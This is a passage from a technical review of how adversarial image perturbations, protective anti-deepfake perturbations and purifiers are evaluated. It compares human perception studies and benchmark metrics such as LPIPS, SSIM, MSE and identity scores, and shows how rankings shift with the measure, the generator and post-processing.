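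The alternatives to norms failed as well. Sen and colleagues rejected 1 − SSIM, computed over evenly weighted 7-by-7-pixel windows, and an earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance that treats each image as a histogram. They also rejected distances between the last-layer features of Inception V3. In those features, the just-noticeable PGD version of the macaw was 13.6 from the original, compared with 1.8 for the scattered red values. Because PGD had attacked Inception itself, it changed the features much more than the picture's appearance. Bezirganyan's control experiment later found a similar bias when LPIPS used the attacked network.

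A failed test of this kind shows that a measure doesn't match perception exactly, and probably no simple formula would. The size of each measure's error is more informative than its rejection. Several of the patterns were deliberately extreme, such as a change to a single pixel, and there were only three photographs. But the gap between adversarial noise and smooth shifts doesn't depend on the extreme patterns, and it matters for anyone who compares attacks by norm.

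*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) replaced the norm in an attack with human choices. Each question asked participants to pick, from up to 20 candidate images, those closest to the original. An evolutionary search then generated new candidates from their picks, and about ten questions were enough to reach an image that the classifier got wrong. Different people's judgements of closeness were consistent, but their selections could differ from those based on L1 distance. This suggests that disagreement between people is not the only reason norms fit human judgements badly.

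### A high correlation for LPIPS

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, reached a more favourable conclusion about network features. They wanted to train classifiers against all perturbations within a given LPIPS distance, so they needed to know whether that distance tracks how visible the perturbations are across different kinds of attack.

The researchers recruited participants online and showed them an original photograph and an attacked version in random order, each for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen between them. Participants then said whether the two were the same or different. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths. They also included pairs of identical images, which people called different 4.1% of the time. The table gives the share of "different" answers for the attacked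 pairs.

| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG coefficients | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Small spatial distortions | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD, limited by LPIPS | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA, limited by LPIPS | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Across these attacks and strengths, the average LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet features had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. AlexNet features did better than those of the other networks tested, and better than L2 or SSIM.

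This does not necessarily contradict Sen and colleagues' finding that network features failed, because they never tested LPIPS. They used only the last hidden layer of Inception, which mainly serves to separate classes, and Inception was also the network under attack. LPIPS uses features from several layers, and Laidlaw and colleagues computed it with AlexNet while attacking other networks. Laidlaw and colleagues also used working attacks, whereas most of Sen and colleagues' patterns were artificial and some changed only a few pixels.

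The two studies also set different standards. Sen and colleagues required a measure to have one fixed value at the point where people start to notice a change. Laidlaw and colleagues required it to rise and fall with visibility across a range of 6% to 75%. A measure can pass the second test and fail the first, because two equally visible attacks can have different scores even when the correlation is 0.94.

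The correlation also describes averages over roughly 130 pairs each, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts the visibility of the change to a single image. Suppose the average score of each group followed visibility perfectly, but the images within a group scattered twice as widely as the group averages did. LPIPS would then correlate with visibility at above 0.98 across the averages, but at only 0.45 across individual images. Someone who wants to know whether one protected portrait looks right needs the correlation across individual images. *SCOOTER* correlates scores with ratings image by image, which may partly explain why its correlations are so low.

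A shared LPIPS limit doesn't guarantee equal visibility. Laidlaw and colleagues designed two attacks, PPGD and LPA, to stay within an LPIPS limit. At the largest limit, people noticed 25% of the PPGD images and 45% of the LPA images. PPGD may have used less of the permitted LPIPS distance, but a reader can't tell this from the limit. In the medium column of their table, the share of images people noticed ranges from 9% to 42%, although Laidlaw and colleagues describe attacks in the same column as similarly visible.

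Their distances omit the channel weights that Zhang and colleagues had fitted to human judgements, and use the square root of the summed squares. Their limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 are therefore on a different scale from the LPIPS scores in most tables and can't serve as thresholds for other papers.

### How visible are 4/255 and 8/255?

Two experiments from 2025 tested the budgets that most papers now use. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people photographs of birds at 224 by 224 pixels, some of them perturbed with L-infinity budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255. The participants first read an explanation of the task and saw examples of clean and perturbed pictures, including one at 8/255. Each person then judged 50 pictures, one at a time, as perturbed or not.

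People almost always missed the weakest perturbations but identified most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that an attack at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful, and that resistance to small perturbations deserves more attention.

In the other experiment, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* ran a side-by-side test of protected portraits with 26 people. The result was at chance level at 4/255 and 60.8% at 8/255. The paper had chosen 4/255 for its method because it considers larger budgets too easy to see, and it lists earlier protections that used about 25/255 and 32/255.

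A perturbation of 8/255 gives 39% in one study, 60.8% in another and over 80% in a third. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because people also answer "different" or "perturbed" when there is no change, and they do so at different rates in different tests. If viewers either see the change or guess, the share who saw it is (h − g) / (1 − g), where g is the rate of such answers when there is no change and h is the rate when there is one. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment g was 4.1%, so 39% becomes 36%. In the paired test a guess is right half the time, so g is 50% and 60.8% becomes 22%. The perturbation was therefore more visible in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, even though the raw figure was lower. At 4/255 the corrected figures are 7% for that experiment and about zero for the paired test.

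For the bird photographs, the correction depends heavily on how often people called clean pictures perturbed. A detection rate of 80% would mean that 78% saw the change if people did so 10% of the time, but only 60% if they did so half the time. Redgrave and Czajka plot the rate for clean pictures but don't correct the detection rates for it. False alarms were a risk in this survey because four in five pictures were perturbed, and anyone who noticed that had a reason to answer "perturbed" when in doubt.

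Detection was probably easier in the survey because participants had seen what the noise looks like. Each survey also contained only ten bird photographs, each in five versions, so people could compare a picture with another version they remembered. There is therefore no single figure for the visibility of 8/255. Averaged over ordinary photographs, it is low for someone who has one second to look and high for someone who has studied an example of the noise.

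The chance-level result at 4/255 means that the experiment found no sign that people could see the perturbation. How strong this evidence is depends on the number of choices. With 260 choices in total, for instance, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, so a true rate of 55% could easily be mistaken for chance.

### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference unless the data contradict that. Too few participants, careless answers or an insensitive task can make it miss a difference that exists, so a researcher who wants to call an attack invisible would benefit from running a worse experiment. *SCOOTER* avoids this by requiring researchers to assume that perturbed and real images look different until the data show that any difference is too small to matter.

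In this method, participants rate single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each person sees 50 real and 50 attacked images at random, plus six attention checks. The researchers then run two tests on the average ratings. One must rule out that real images score more than 0.2 points above attacked ones, and the other that they score more than 0.2 below. The researchers may call the images equivalent only if both tests succeed. They based the tolerance of 0.2 on simulations with random subsets of participants from the first three experiments. It reflects the widest range in the average rating of real images between groups.

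The two kinds of test can disagree, as these invented numbers show. Suppose ten people rate real images 0.3 points higher than attacked ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.87. The interval includes zero, so an ordinary test finds no significant difference. But a true gap of 0.6 would fit the data as well as a gap of zero, so the equivalence test rightly fails. In a larger study, the gap might be 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.16. An ordinary test would then find a significant difference, but the images would count as equivalent because the whole interval lies within the tolerance.

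Each person rates many images, some people are stricter than others, and some photographs look odd even before anyone attacks them. Treating all the ratings as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. *SCOOTER* therefore uses a statistical model with separate terms for differences between people and between images.

The 346 participants rated six attacks that have no norm limit. Three of the attacks recolour pictures, and three use diffusion models.

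| Attack | Type | Attacked images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | Colour | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DA | Diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Colour | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

No attack passed the equivalence test, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance. Gaps this large show that people can see a difference. Failing the test wouldn't prove this by itself, just as a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no difference. The papers that introduced these attacks had presented them as hard to notice. *SCOOTER*'s versions may be more conspicuous than the originals, because they had to fool a classifier trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255.

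Ratings of real images also differed between groups. Participants who saw AdvPP's images gave real photographs an average of only 0.59, compared with about 1 in most of the other groups, apparently because a subtle attack makes people doubt real photographs too. This difference is twice the tolerance, so average ratings of attacked images from different experiments can't be compared directly. For example, SemAdv's images have a better rating than ACA's, but ACA has the smaller gap between ratings of real and attacked images.

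The test compares averages, so a pass would not rule out an attack that makes some pictures look slightly better than real ones and others clearly worse. The two effects could cancel out.

Computed scores ranked these attacks very differently from how people did. When *SCOOTER* combined eight scores, most of which compare whole sets of images, NCF came first, although people had found it the most obvious of the six attacks. NCF also had by far the best Fréchet distance, a measure like FID but computed with a different network. Some of that advantage may come from sample size, because Fréchet distances tend to be larger for smaller sets, and NCF succeeded on about 2,700 images while AdvPP succeeded on about 240. The attacks with the most images mostly had the best Fréchet distances.

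A study of this kind costs about £215 per attack, mainly in payments to participants. *SCOOTER* also tried OpenAI's multimodal model GPT-4o as a substitute, at about $5. The model recognised the recolouring attacks but gave AdvPP's images an average score of +0.50, whereas people gave them −0.52. It could therefore screen out crude attacks, but would have missed most images from the subtlest one.

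### What the viewer knows

The designs differ most in whether viewers can compare an image with its original and whether they know that someone may have altered it.

| Study | Task | Original available | Warned of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | Choose a label | No | No |
| Sen and colleagues | Strengthen a change until it shows | Yes, by stepping back | Yes |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Same or different | Yes, just before or after | Yes |
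| Redgrave and Czajka | Perturbed or not | Only among the other pictures | Yes, with examples |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack* | Pick the perturbed image | Yes, side by side | Yes |
| *SCOOTER* | Rate how real an image looks | Only by chance, among the other pictures | Yes, with examples |

Showing viewers the original image can change how the attacks rank as well as how often they are detected. ACA generates new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals. Anyone who saw the two together would spot the difference at once, but viewers who judged single images rated ACA second best of the six attacks. Similarly, a slight, uniform change in brightness may be visible when the two versions appear side by side, even though the changed version looks like an ordinary photograph on its own.

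For an attack on a classifier, the relevant viewer is usually someone who inspects incoming images. Sen and colleagues point out that the inspector may never see the original, although their own participants did. With protective perturbations, the owner of a portrait has both versions and can compare them for as long as they like, which is close to the paired test. People who see the portrait online have only the published version and no reason to be suspicious.

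None of these six experiments measured how often unsuspecting viewers notice bounded noise. Sharif and colleagues gave participants no warning, but asked them only what the picture showed. The other five told participants to look for changes, so their detection rates are probably higher than the rates at which people would notice the same perturbations while scrolling past. Screening also raises detection rates, because it leaves participants who are more careful than the average viewer. *SCOOTER* invited 599 people and used the ratings of 346 after checking colour vision, comprehension and attention, and Sen and colleagues dropped 26 of their 68 participants.

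Viewing time ranged from one second per image in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment to about a minute per trial in Sen and colleagues'. *SCOOTER*'s participants took roughly ten seconds per image, and the two groups that saw the subtlest diffusion attacks took longer than the rest. The blank screen in Laidlaw and colleagues' design also makes the task harder, because without it a change would appear as a flicker. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, the picture changed in place as people pressed the key, which may help explain why they noticed adversarial noise of only 2 to 4 levels.

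Online experiments give researchers little control over the display. Sharif and colleagues showed each thumbnail at its original size and at two and four times that size, because a picture 32 pixels wide is tiny on a modern screen. Sen and colleagues had no participants on phones, and *SCOOTER* accepts only participants on desktop computers, but screen resolution still varies. A protected portrait 512 pixels wide may fill a third of one monitor and a small corner of another, and a phone may shrink it enough to average out much of the noise. A detection rate from any of these studies therefore applies to a mixture of viewing conditions, and it could be considerably higher among people who zoom in.

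## Benchmarks of protective perturbations

A protective perturbation must be hard to see and must spoil what a generator makes from the photograph. Researchers use even more measures for the damage than for the visibility. Baek and colleagues tested seven defences against eight deepfake generators, using the same portraits and scoring code throughout. When two of their measures rank the defences differently on one generator, the disagreement comes from the measures, because both are applied to the same images.

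### Sixteen papers, sixteen sets of measures

Baek and colleagues began by listing the 18 measures used in 16 earlier papers on this kind of defence. PSNR is the most common, but only nine papers use it. MSE, SSIM and identity loss, which compares faces, appear in seven papers each, and LPIPS in six. Seven measures appear in only one paper each. No two papers use the same set of measures, and 42 of the 120 possible pairs have no measure in common.

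Papers that share a measure may still apply it differently. Some calculate identity loss between the deepfakes made from the clean and protected photographs, and others between the original photograph and the deepfake. Several papers report a success rate, the share of deepfakes from protected photographs that differ from the clean version's deepfake by at least 0.05, usually in mean squared error. A masked version leaves the unchanged background out of the average, which gives larger distances. *Defending Deepfake via Texture Feature Perturbation* (Zhang, Chen and Wang, 2025) reports a success rate of 35% for the defence CMUA against the generator StarGAN, while Zheng and colleagues report a masked rate of 100%. The mask may not explain the whole gap, since the two papers also used different versions of the portrait collection CelebA.

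Papers can report very different success rates for the same defence, even when they use the same measure and the same image collection. For DF-RAP against StarGAN, Zhang and colleagues report 0.23%, and Baek and colleagues report 100%. The two teams probably ran DF-RAP at different strengths, since its protected portraits were closer to the originals in Zhang and colleagues' comparison (a PSNR of 38.8 dB, against 34.9 dB in Baek and colleagues'). Baek and colleagues also computed each perturbation against the generator they then tested.

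Mean distance and success rate can rank defences differently within one paper. In Zhang and colleagues' results, averaged over five generators, CMUA is fourth of five defences by distance (0.042) but second by success rate (39%). Anti-Forgery has a larger mean distance, 0.110, but a success rate of only 25%. Most of its mean comes from StarGAN, where the distance is 0.484. Once every StarGAN image has passed the threshold, further damage raises the mean but not the success rate. CMUA's distances lie between 0.029 and 0.052 on all five generators, close enough to the threshold for many images to pass it.

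### Four kinds of disruption

Baek and colleagues sort disruption scores into four groups and use one from each in their main comparison.

| Group | Main measure | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | MSE | Differences in pixel values between the clean and protected deepfakes |
| Perceptual | LPIPS | Differences in network features between the same two deepfakes |
| Identity | Calibrated identity ratio | How far each deepfake's face is from the original person's |
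| Visual quality | BRISQUE | Unnatural pixel statistics in the protected deepfake alone |

Higher scores mean stronger protection on all four. Three of the generators edit attributes such as hair colour or age, and five swap faces, putting the protected person's face into somebody else's picture. A face swap keeps most of the other picture, so its pixel error can be small even if the wrong person appears in it. Someone who wants to stay out of deepfakes would consider that a success, but it would barely raise the MSE.

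Identity loss uses a face-recognition network, ArcFace, which turns each face into a list of numbers. The loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two such lists, so it is 0 for a perfect match and about 1 for unrelated faces. But generators alter faces even without any protection. Baek and colleagues therefore divide by that baseline:

Calibrated identity ratio = 1 − L(x, G(x)) / L(x, G(f(x)))

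Here L is identity loss, x is the original photograph, f(x) is its protected version and G is the generator. If the deepfake made from x is 0.3 from the original person and the one made from f(x) is 0.6, the ratio is 0.5. If the protection makes no difference, the ratio is 0, and negative values also count as 0.

Identity loss is usually measured between the deepfakes made from the unprotected and protected photographs, and it can rank defences wrongly. On the generator DiffAE, Latent Attack has a higher identity loss than PGD (0.506 against 0.284) but a lower calibrated ratio (0.012 against 0.118). Its deepfakes differ from those made without protection, but they resemble the person in the photograph almost as much. Baek and colleagues attribute its high identity loss mainly to artefacts in the background.

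The correction works because the ratio measures distance from the original photograph. For a given photograph and generator, the numerator is the same for every defence, so L(x, G(f(x))) alone would rank the defences in the same way, apart from ties at zero. The division does affect comparisons between generators, because it puts a ceiling on the ratio that depends on how far the clean deepfake is from the original. If that distance is already 0.6 and unrelated faces are about 1 apart, the ratio can hardly exceed 0.4. With a clean distance of 0.1, it could reach 0.9. A ratio of 0.4 could therefore mean near-complete protection on one generator and partial protection on another.

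### How the order changes

Of the seven defences, PGD searches for the perturbation that makes the clean and protected deepfakes differ most. Disrupting does the same while simulating blur, and DF-RAP while simulating JPEG compression, so that the effect survives them. Anti-Forgery changes only the colour channels of Lab space. Latent Attack targets the features that the generator extracts from the photograph. SCOL and NullSwap need no access to the generator. They use trained networks to redraw the photograph so that the person's identity does not carry over to the deepfake. These are the results on SimSwap, a face-swapping generator, with ranks in brackets.

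| Defence | MSE | LPIPS | Identity ratio | BRISQUE | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0440 (1) | 0.096 (1) | 0.441 (3) | 1.79 (2) | 1.75 |
| Disrupting | 0.0320 (2) | 0.080 (2) | 0.382 (4) | 1.93 (1) | 2.25 |
| DF-RAP | 0.0238 (3) | 0.070 (3) | 0.371 (5) | 1.42 (4) | 3.75 |
| Latent Attack | 0.0123 (5) | 0.065 (4) | 0.614 (1) | 0.82 (7) | 4.25 |
| NullSwap | 0.0060 (6) | 0.036 (6) | 0.511 (2) | 1.00 (6) | 5.00 |
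| Anti-Forgery | 0.0190 (4) | 0.058 (5) | 0.294 (7) | 1.24 (5) | 5.25 |
| SCOL | 0.0050 (7) | 0.032 (7) | 0.352 (6) | 1.74 (3) | 5.75 |

Latent Attack ranks fifth by MSE, first by identity and last by BRISQUE. Its success rate at the 0.05 threshold is zero, although its average identity loss is 1.02, about what two unrelated faces would give. On DiffAE, NullSwap similarly ranks sixth by MSE (0.0053) but first by identity (0.503).

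PGD ranks first by MSE on five of the eight generators but first by identity on none. This is partly because PGD directly maximises the difference between the two deepfakes, which is the kind of damage MSE measures. Latent Attack ranks first by identity on five, NullSwap on two and Anti-Forgery on one.

MSE can also include damage that nobody would see. PGD's average MSE on the generator StyleCLIP is 5.41, but two displayable images can have an MSE of at most 4, because the pixel scale runs from −1 to 1. Some of the raw outputs must therefore have gone beyond the displayable range, and ordinary software would clip those values before showing the picture.

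Changing the generator can reorder the defences as much as changing the measure. Anti-Forgery ranks first on StarGAN by MSE, LPIPS and identity, but last on DiffAE by all four measures, with its MSE falling from 1.618 on StarGAN to 0.002 on DiffAE. The results also depend on the photographs. When the portraits come from another collection, FFHQ, Anti-Forgery's MSE on DiffAE is 14 times as high (0.027), and it rises to third by LPIPS.

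A generator's settings may even decide which method ranks first. DiffAE builds its output in a chosen number of denoising steps. PGD's MSE on DiffAE is 0.120 with 10 steps, close to the 0.119 in the main comparison, but only 0.038 with 20 steps and 0.019 with 200. The 20-step figure is lower than the main results for Latent Attack (0.062) and SCOL (0.055). Baek and colleagues varied the steps only for PGD, so the other methods' MSE might fall as much. Still, PGD's first place by MSE could depend on the small number of steps.

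Defences against fine-tuning, in which someone trains a generator on a person's photographs, show the same instability. Ye and colleagues used six measures to score the portraits generated after fine-tuning, and four of the eight protections came first on at least one measure. PhotoGuard is the strongest by BRISQUE and the weakest by LIQE, although both score the quality of a single image.

### What an average rank hides

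Baek and colleagues combine the four measures by ranking the defences on each one and averaging the ranks, where the lowest average is best. This avoids adding scores with incompatible scales. PGD has the lowest average rank on five generators, and Anti-Forgery, Latent Attack and NullSwap each have the lowest on one.

The ranking depends on which measures are averaged. On the face-swapping generator BlendFace, MSE and LPIPS put all seven defences in the same order, so that order counts twice. With both included, PGD comes first with an average of 3.00. Without MSE, Latent Attack and NullSwap share first place at 3.00, and PGD drops to third at 3.67. Baek and colleagues picked one measure from each group to avoid such redundancy, but their own analysis showed that pixel and perceptual measures are correlated on face-swapping generators.

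A defence's overall rank also depends on which other defences it is compared with. On the face-swapping generator DiffFace, NullSwap ranks first overall without being first on any single measure, ahead of Latent Attack, which is first on three.

| Defence | MSE | LPIPS | Identity | BRISQUE | Average rank | Without Disrupting and DF-RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NullSwap | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
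| Latent Attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| SCOL | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Latent Attack would have had the best average rank if the benchmark had left out Disrupting and DF-RAP. Neither of those defences was in contention for first place, and removing them would not have changed any of the top three's scores. But both ranked above Latent Attack on BRISQUE, so removing them would have improved its rank on that measure. Average rank is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method known to have this property. An author can therefore improve a method's average rank, even unintentionally, by choosing which other defences to include.

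Ranks also ignore the size of a difference. On DiffFace, Latent Attack's BRISQUE is 1.40 and the next score up is 1.72, while on DiffAE, PGD scores 96.5 and the runner-up 38.4. Both gaps count as one place. A tiny gap can therefore decide the winner. On StarGAN, Anti-Forgery beats PGD with portraits from CelebA-HQ but loses to it with those from VGGFace2-HQ. The reversal comes entirely from LPIPS, where PGD leads on VGGFace2-HQ by 0.670 to 0.668.

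BRISQUE has a quarter of the weight in these averages, which may be too much. Baek and colleagues found that it hardly correlates with the other measures, and they conclude that it captures a separate kind of damage. But a score that mostly responded to things unrelated to the protection would also show little correlation. Their results on DiffFace suggest this second explanation, because compressing PGD's protected photographs as JPEGs left BRISQUE unchanged to four decimal places. The main comparison also gives no BRISQUE scores for clean deepfakes, so readers can't tell whether a defence made the outputs worse than they would have been without it.

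Baek and colleagues support the average rank with example deepfakes in which the better-ranked defences cause more visible damage. This is a useful check, but it favours the kind of damage that MSE and LPIPS detect. A defence that led to a clean, convincing picture of the wrong person would seem to have failed to anyone who didn't know whose face the picture should have shown.

The comprehensive defence success rate, one of the listed measures, doesn't use ranks. It counts an image as protected if its MSE exceeds 0.05, its identity loss exceeds 0.6 or its LPIPS exceeds 0.35. A defence's score therefore doesn't depend on the other defences in the comparison, and a defence that works only on identity can still count as a success. But adding a criterion can't lower the rate, so a paper with more criteria will tend to report more successes.

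### Which protected photograph looks most like the original?

None of the four measures in the average applies to the protected photograph itself. Baek and colleagues compare it with the original in an appendix. There they use LEAT, a version of Latent Attack computed on several generators at once, instead of Latent Attack. These are the figures for perturbations aimed at StarGAN.

| Defence | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
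|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Forgery | 42.5 (1) | 0.976 (1) | 0.0004 (1) |
| NullSwap | 30.5 (6) | 0.946 (2) | 0.0137 (2) |
| PGD | 34.8 (3) | 0.871 (5) | 0.0225 (3) |
| Disrupting | 33.3 (4) | 0.897 (3) | 0.0639 (4) |
| DF-RAP | 34.9 (2) | 0.876 (4) | 0.0772 (5) |
| LEAT | 32.1 (5) | 0.793 (6) | 0.1086 (6) |
| SCOL | 18.6 (7) | 0.581 (7) | 0.2145 (7) |

PGD ranks fifth by SSIM and third by LPIPS. Disrupting has a better SSIM than PGD, but its LPIPS is almost three times as high. For perturbations aimed at SimSwap, SSIM and LPIPS rank all seven defences in the same order, so the two rankings don't always differ.

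NullSwap's results vary most between measures, on both generators. Baek and colleagues write that defences that redraw the photograph, such as NullSwap and SCOL, tend to change it more than those that add a bounded perturbation. The PSNR results support this, but NullSwap ranks second on both SSIM and LPIPS. A slight shift in brightness or colour across the whole picture would produce this pattern, because it increases the squared error but leaves local detail intact.

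Photographs protected with SCOL differ from the originals much more than those protected with any other method, yet SCOL has the second-best average rank on DiffAE. The benchmark does not adjust for this difference, although a fair comparison of disruption would need equally visible perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of five defences contains a similar reversal. DF-RAP is second by PSNR but fourth by both SSIM and LPIPS.

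The budget can also reverse the ranking of methods. In Ye and colleagues' tests at 4/255, MetaCloak's portraits are closest to the originals by PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and the colour measure CIEDE2000, and FSGM is seventh of eight on all four. At 16/255, FSGM is first on every measure except LPIPS, where it is second, and MetaCloak falls to sixth by LPIPS. Tests at only one budget could therefore make either method look less visible than the other. SimAC is sixth on all four measures at 4/255, although Ye and colleagues conclude that it is hard to see at low budgets. It has the best LPIPS at 16/255 and on average over the budgets.

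### The colour-space explanation

*Anti-I2V*, which perturbs the two colour channels of Lab space, ranked last of six methods by SSIM but third by LPIPS. The third place means little by itself, because five of the six scored between 0.191 and 0.206 on LPIPS, and only Mist, at 0.271, was clearly worse.

The paper's explanation is that PSNR and SSIM penalise colour shifts unfairly, which conveniently discounts the two measures on which the method does badly. The explanation also depends on SSIM responding to colour, which the standard greyscale version barely does.

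Working in Lab space doesn't have to produce a low SSIM. Anti-Forgery perturbs the same two colour channels, and Baek and colleagues found that it had the best PSNR and SSIM of seven defences. However, the two methods may differ in strength.

The low-pass filter in *Anti-I2V* could also explain the low score. After the colour step, the method converts the picture into spatial frequencies, adds a second perturbation, keeps only the lowest quarter of the frequencies and converts the result back. It then limits each pixel's change to 16/255. The published algorithm filters the picture as well as the perturbation, so it removes some of the photograph's own fine detail, which would lower the contrast and structure terms of SSIM. If the program follows the published algorithm, this blurring may have lowered the SSIM at least as much as the colour step did.

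The LPIPS score isn't independent evidence either, because LPIPS is part of what the method optimises. The sign in the published formula would make the method increase the LPIPS distance between the protected photograph and the original. If that sign is a misprint, the method was minimising the measure on which it compares best.

### Compression and blur

Websites often compress photographs, which can again change the defences' ranking. The table gives Baek and colleagues' SimSwap results for protected photographs that were left unchanged, saved as JPEGs at quality 70, or blurred at the stronger of two settings.

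| Defence | MSE, unprocessed | MSE, JPEG | MSE, blur | Identity, unprocessed | Identity, JPEG | Identity, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0440 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 | 0.441 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Disrupting | 0.0320 | 0.0312 | 0.0378 | 0.382 | 0.380 | 0.410 |
| DF-RAP | 0.0238 | 0.0181 | 0.0106 | 0.371 | 0.306 | 0.211 |
| Anti-Forgery | 0.0190 | 0.0000 | 0.0007 | 0.294 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| Latent Attack | 0.0123 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.614 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
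| NullSwap | 0.0060 | 0.0060 | 0.0061 | 0.511 | 0.512 | 0.512 |
| SCOL | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.353 |

After JPEG compression, PGD falls from first to fifth by MSE, and Latent Attack falls from first to fifth by identity. Disrupting leads by MSE and NullSwap by identity, so the two measures still rank different defences first. Blur makes Disrupting slightly stronger, probably because that method simulates blur while computing the perturbation. On StyleCLIP, blur more than doubles Disrupting's MSE, from 0.331 to 0.695.

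Compression can also weaken a defence by one measure and strengthen it by another. When photographs protected with Latent Attack are compressed as JPEGs at quality 90 before reaching DiffAE, the defence's MSE drops from 0.062 to 0.009, but its identity ratio rises from 0.012 to 0.130.

Baek and colleagues summarise robustness as the share of each disruption score that remains after processing, averaged over eight treatments and four measures. PGD averages 0.73 on SimSwap, even though JPEG compression at quality 70 leaves it with 2% of its MSE and 9% of its identity ratio. Three of the eight treatments (the weaker blur and two levels of faint noise) barely change PGD's scores on SimSwap, so they raise the average but are weak tests of robustness.

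A ratio also favours defences that had little effect to begin with. On DiffAE, Anti-Forgery has the best robustness score of the seven defences, 0.97, but ranks last on every measure of disruption.

The robustness scores for the face-swapping generator DiffSwap appear to be wrong. They range from 0.35 to 0.46, which would mean that processing destroys more than half of the protection. But PGD's MSE and LPIPS are the same after all eight treatments as before, and its identity ratio never falls. Only its BRISQUE changes sign, from 4.0 to about −4.9, even with the weaker blur. Dividing the second value by the first gives about −1.2, and averaging that with ratios of 1 for the other three measures gives 0.45, close to the published 0.44. The low score therefore comes entirely from BRISQUE, and the change of sign looks more like an inconsistency in the calculation than an effect of the processing.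 Even with consistent signs, a ratio of BRISQUE scores would mean little, because a BRISQUE of zero doesn't mean that an image is undamaged.

Processing can also damage a face by itself, which may make the defence look more effective than it is. *Anti-I2V* measures how well faces in the generated video match the person in the photograph, so a lower score is better for the owner. The purifier DiffPure, which is meant to remove the protection, lowers the score from 0.46 to 0.33. For a version of the method that perturbs ordinary RGB values, the score falls from 0.55 to the same 0.33, so DiffPure has probably altered the face itself. Running DiffPure on unprotected photographs would show how much of the drop is due to the protection.

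### When the attacker retrains

An attacker can try to weaken a defence by retraining the generator on protected photographs. Zheng and colleagues tested two older defences, CMUA and FOUND, against this attack on four generators. Before retraining, FOUND had a slightly higher masked success rate than CMUA (97.6% against 96.7%), but afterwards CMUA's was higher (79.1% against 70.4%).

The two defences also swap places on average masked distance, but in the opposite direction. CMUA leads 0.20 to 0.17 before retraining, and FOUND leads 0.11 to 0.08 afterwards. This reversal may come from a copying error, because FOUND's masked distance, FID, PSNR and SSIM on the retrained StarGAN are identical to CMUA's on the original StarGAN with a different set of portraits. If StarGAN is excluded, CMUA has the larger masked distance both before and after retraining, but the defences still swap places on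 success rate.

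## Restored images: likeness to the original and correct classification

A purifier is meant to undo an attack before the classifier sees the image. Scoring it by how closely its output matches the clean original can be misleading, because a close match can still get the wrong label. Diffusion purifiers usually produce images that are far from the original but are still classified correctly.

### How purifiers work

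A denoiser is a network trained on pairs of attacked and clean images to predict the perturbation and subtract it. A compression defence encodes the image in fewer bits and then decodes it, aiming to lose the perturbation along with other details.

Some generative purifiers build a new picture instead of editing the attacked one. CMAP, the method in *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024), searches for several image-generator inputs that produce pictures similar to the attacked one, as measured by mean absolute error and SSIM. The classifier labels each output, and CMAP takes the most common label. If the search runs too long, the outputs match the attacked picture so closely that they reproduce the perturbation, so CMAP adds a penalty that keeps the search close to the generator's usual inputs.

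Diffusion purifiers add random noise to the attacked image to mask the perturbation, then use a diffusion model to remove the noise. Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known example, DiffPure, in 2022. Too little noise leaves some of the perturbation intact, and too much erases the object. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) gives DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet under a 4/255 attack as 40.6%, 48.2% and 41.7% at three increasing noise levels. On clean images, the figures are 74.0%, 72.9% and 61.7%.

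Most papers report standard accuracy, measured on clean images that have passed through the purifier, and robust accuracy, measured on attacked ones. Some also compare the restored image with the clean original using PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

### Doing nothing scores well

At 8/255, a purifier that returns the attacked image unchanged has a PSNR of at least 30 dB (see the section on pixel norms), but it corrects none of the classifier's mistakes. Working purifiers have a much lower PSNR. The table comes from *DBLP* (2025), which takes its first two rows from *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024), the paper that introduced OSCP.

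| Purifier | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 24.11 | 0.716 | 0.262 |
| OSCP | 24.13 | 0.734 | 0.237 |
| DBLP | 26.03 | 0.766 | 0.101 |

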